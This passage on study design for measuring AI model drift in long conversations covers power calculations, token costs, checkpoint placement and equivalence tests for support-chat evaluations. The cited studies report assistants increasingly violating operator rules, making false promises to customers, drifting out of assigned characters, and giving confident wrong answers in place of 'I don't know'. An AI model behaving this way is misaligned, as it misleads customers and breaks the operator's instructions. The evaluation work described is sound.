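For the support chats, the evaluator can fit a line to each pilot chat and calculate the standard deviation of the fitted rises from turn 1 to turn 40. If the true rises vary by 15 percentage points and the noise in the yes-or-no marks adds another 17, the fitted rises have a standard deviation of √(15² + 17²) ≈ 22.7 points. To detect an average rise of 5 points with 80% power in a 5% test, the evaluator needs:

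number of chats = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (22.7/5)² ≈ 162

Comparing the drift of two assistants takes twice as many chats for each, because both slopes are uncertain.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the required number. With 20 pilot chats, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation would run from 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate, so the required number could be anywhere from 94 to 346. Zhao and Edland recommend repeating the calculation over a range of plausible variances. They also warn against taking the variance only from patients on placebo, because responses to a treatment add variation. Similarly, a pilot that used only filler histories could miss much of the variation in drift between real chats.

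In principle, the pilot can differ in length from the main study. Using data from 330 Alzheimer's patients, Zhao and Edland calculated that a trial with measurements every three months would need 360 patients per group if it lasted 18 months and 296 if it lasted 24. But planning from a pilot of a different length assumes that the trend is a straight line. In *How important is the linearity assumption in a sample size calculation*, Morgan, White and Frost (2023) simulated pilots and the trials planned from them. When trends were curved, power stayed close to the planned level if the pilot and the trial used the same measurement times and the treatment effect grew in proportion to time. If the measurement times differed, power could be too high or too low. A drift pilot should therefore have conversations as long as those in the main study and use the same checkpoints.

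The pilot should supply the variances, but the smallest drift worth detecting should depend on what matters to the operator, because effects estimated from a pilot can be very wrong. In one coding task, Ding and colleagues first ran a single trial per condition, and the model took 5.6 times as long per turn after a real session as in a fresh context. With three trials, the ratio was 0.91.

### The cost of long conversations

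At every turn, the model rereads the whole history. If each turn adds 300 tokens, a conversation of T turns requires the model to process about:

300 × (1 + 2 + … + T) = 300 × T(T + 1)/2 tokens

A 40-turn chat contains 12,000 tokens of text, but the model processes 246,000. At 80 turns it processes 972,000, about four times as many. With the variances from the earlier table, the token budget for 50 chats of 40 turns could instead buy:

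| Turns | Conversations | Standard error of the average slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 745 | 0.0041 |
| 25 | 126 | 0.0030 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.0034 |
| 80 | 12 | 0.0059 |

The best length here is about 25 turns, but only if the trend is linear. A 25-turn study has no data on turn 40, so an operator who needs to know what happens that late has to pay for longer conversations. Some providers charge less for history they have already processed, which makes long conversations relatively cheaper.

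### Turns, tokens, time and compactions

Evaluators can measure how far a conversation has gone in turns, tokens, elapsed time or compactions. Turns are a natural unit if drift comes from repeated exchanges, such as a customer repeatedly asking for a refund, while tokens are more relevant if the instructions lose influence as text accumulates. The number of tokens per turn can differ greatly between studies. The main ContextEcho session averaged nearly eight agent steps per user turn, so 100 turns of coding may involve far more text than 100 turns of chat.

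Elapsed time matters when people return to the same conversation over days. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) gave participants two ten-minute chats and acknowledges that the riskiest uses, such as companionship and emotional support, extend over many sessions and days. Simulating 200 turns in an hour would not reproduce such use, because the user's life and mood change between sessions.

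Compaction replaces earlier turns with a summary, so the model reads less text even though the number of turns keeps rising. Comparing measurements from just before and just after a compaction can therefore help separate the effect of text length from that of turn count, although any difference could also come from content the summary left out.

Turns and tokens normally increase together, so separating them requires a deliberate design. The shop could vary them independently:

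| | 3,000 tokens in total | 12,000 tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 300 per turn | 1,200 per turn |
| 40 turns | 75 per turn | 300 per turn |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of turns at equal text length, and comparing the columns shows the effect of text length at equal turns. These comparisons don't fully separate the two effects, because very short and very long messages also differ in content.

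Kruthof's *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) reports that token count did not predict drift among conversations in which the user kept demanding changes. This suggests the demands mattered more than the amount of text. But each conversation had only six turns, so the finding may not extend to much longer ones.

### A fixed horizon or natural endings

With a fixed horizon, every chat contributes equally to the early and late turns. Letting chats end naturally reflects real use but leaves few chats at the late turns. If 5% of customers left after each turn, only 14% would reach turn 40, and the shop would need to start about 740 chats to have 100 at that turn. Zhao and Edland's formulas can allow for dropout, but not when it depends on unobserved scores. Customers may leave because of how the assistant behaves, as the survival examples showed.

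With simulated customers, the evaluator can run every chat to the same maximum length and report the violation rate at each turn. Weighting those rates by the share of real chats that reach each turn estimates how many violations customers would receive, provided that the chats that last resemble the ones that end early. The maximum should cover the longest conversations that concern the operator, even if they are rare, because drift has the most time to develop in them.

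### Where to place the checkpoints

If each probe costs money, the evaluator has to choose which turns to test. According to *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change*, lengthening a study usually helps more than adding measurements within the same period. If the duration is fixed, the trend is linear and the correlation between measurements is constant, Basagaña and Spiegelman find that measuring only at the start and end is the best use of money, unless a participant's first measurement costs more than five times as much as each later one.

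Intermediate checkpoints are still useful because they show whether the trend is linear. Evenly spaced checkpoints cover the whole conversation but can miss an early change, as the ContextEcho onset measurements showed. Ding and colleagues took those measurements at steps 1, 5, 25, 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 1,500, which are closer together early in the session.

Placing checkpoints early does not necessarily make the slope less precise. For the support chats, the squared distances from the average probe turn add up to 961 for probes at turns 1, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and to 1,055 for probes at turns 1, 2, 5, 13 and 40. If all chats drift equally, the early design's standard error is therefore about 5% smaller. However, the early design depends heavily on turn 40 and has no probes between turns 13 and 40, so adding a sixth probe at turn 26 would be sensible.

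### Ten checkpoints in 100-round dialogues

Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran only 36 dialogues with each of seven models. Each dialogue lasted just over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. The 36 dialogues covered every combination of nine character settings (eight fictional characters and no character), two types of dialogue, and two random orders of the user messages.

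In one experiment, researchers cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from an empty history to the full one, and placed each history before questions from five test sets. One set had 450 safe and unsafe requests. Because every question reused the same histories, the researchers did not have to generate a new 100-round dialogue for each question. The experiment still took about 700 hours of GPU time.

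With 102 rounds, the first checkpoint after the empty history comes at round 11. By then, answers to questions about the character were already significantly worse and refusals of unsafe requests were more common, so these tests cannot show whether the change took one round or ten. Scores for the replies within the dialogues gave finer timing. When users set tasks, the models played their characters significantly less faithfully from round 7 onward than at the start. In interviews about the character, the decline was significant only in the final rounds. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished replies in character from ordinary ones had fallen by 41% (95% interval: 37% to 46%).

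The two types of dialogue could contain different amounts of text at the same round, so Luz de Araujo and colleagues plotted the scores against tokens instead of rounds. The difference between the types remained. The longest dialogues had 60,000 to 110,000 tokens and fitted within every model's context limit, so exceeding that limit does not explain the decline either. But within each type, tokens and rounds increased together, so the experiment does not show which of them causes the decline.

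The large number of questions can also make the study seem bigger than it is. For each model and dialogue type, only 16 histories involve a character, and the two orders for each character use the same user messages. Asking 450 questions after each history measures that history's effect precisely but provides little evidence about how other conversations would affect the model.

### Length and accuracy on BoolQ

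*Is Length Really A Liability?* (Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026) varied conversation length by asking three small open models 999 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark. Each question appeared both alone and as the last message in conversations of 6, 11, 16 and 21 turns. The earlier turns asked the model to confirm instructions, discuss related topics, explain invented terms, or respond to prompts that nudged it towards the wrong answer. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Each model answered 17 versions of every question, about 17,000 in total. Running the same test on closed commercial models would have cost more than the available funding.

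When the questions appeared alone, Qwen2.5 answered 72% correctly, Phi-4-mini 61% and DeepSeek-7B 14%. Longer conversations usually did not reduce accuracy. For Phi-4-mini, the odds of a correct rather than a wrong answer rose with length in all four kinds of conversation.

Only Qwen2.5 declined significantly, and only after misleading prompts. Its log-odds of giving a correct answer rather than a wrong one fell by 0.015 per turn, which lowers the odds by about 20% between turns 6 and 21. Its odds of answering "I don't know" rather than giving a wrong answer fell by about 65%, so wrong answers increasingly replaced "I don't know".

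Neergaard and colleagues intended the confirmations to test length alone, but the longer versions also contain more instructions. The 21-turn version, for example, includes an instruction to avoid hedging in the final answer, which could itself change how often the model says "I don't know". Repeating neutral confirmations without adding instructions would isolate length better. The results also don't cover conversations longer than 21 turns.

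### What a finding of no drift permits

As the earlier power calculation showed, a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small. When ContextEcho measured the onset of drift, the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 after five agent steps was +0.04, with an interval from −0.40 to +0.48, so substantial drift could already have begun.

Evaluators can use an equivalence test to check whether any change is too small to matter. They choose a margin before seeing the data, then test whether the change is above the margin's lower limit and below its upper limit. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

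Ding and colleagues use this idea to conclude that compaction neither resets nor amplifies drift. Across 169 compactions, the drift gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.019. The whole interval lies within their planned margin of ±0.08, which is a stricter test than requiring only the 90% interval to fit.

The margin was wide, however, compared with the average drift gap in these sessions, which was only about 0.165. Compaction could have removed 0.074 of that gap, or 45%, and still passed. The data rule out a complete reset on average, but not a substantial reduction. A margin set as a fraction of the original gap would have made this clearer.

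Showing that drift is small can take more data than detecting it. Based on the pilot figures for the support chats and a margin of 5 points, a sample of 100 chats would have only a 42% chance of passing the equivalence test even if the average rise were zero. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 177 chats. Passing the test also wouldn't show that individual chats are stable, because the average could be zero if some chats get worse while others improve.

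### When no conversation fails

If none of n independent conversations contains a failure, the evaluator can find the largest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of this result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If none of n conversations fails, the upper 95% confidence limit for the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For example, if 100 support chats all reached turn 40 without a false promise, the limit would be about 3%. A shop with 10,000 such chats a month could still have up to about 300 with a false promise by that turn. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 chats without a failure.

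The evaluator should not divide 3 by the 4,000 replies, because replies from the same chat are not independent. Shared scripts weaken the result further. If the 100 chats came from 20 scripts and every run of a script behaved the same way, the study would have only 20 independent observations and the limit would be 14%. Missed violations also raise the limit, from 3% to 3.7% if the judge catches 80% of failed chats and flags none of the 100.

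The limit applies only up to the horizon of 40 turns. An assistant that always keeps its rule through turn 40 and always breaks it at turn 41 would get the same perfect result in this study as one that never breaks it. Running more 40-turn chats would lower the limit but would not distinguish between these two assistants.
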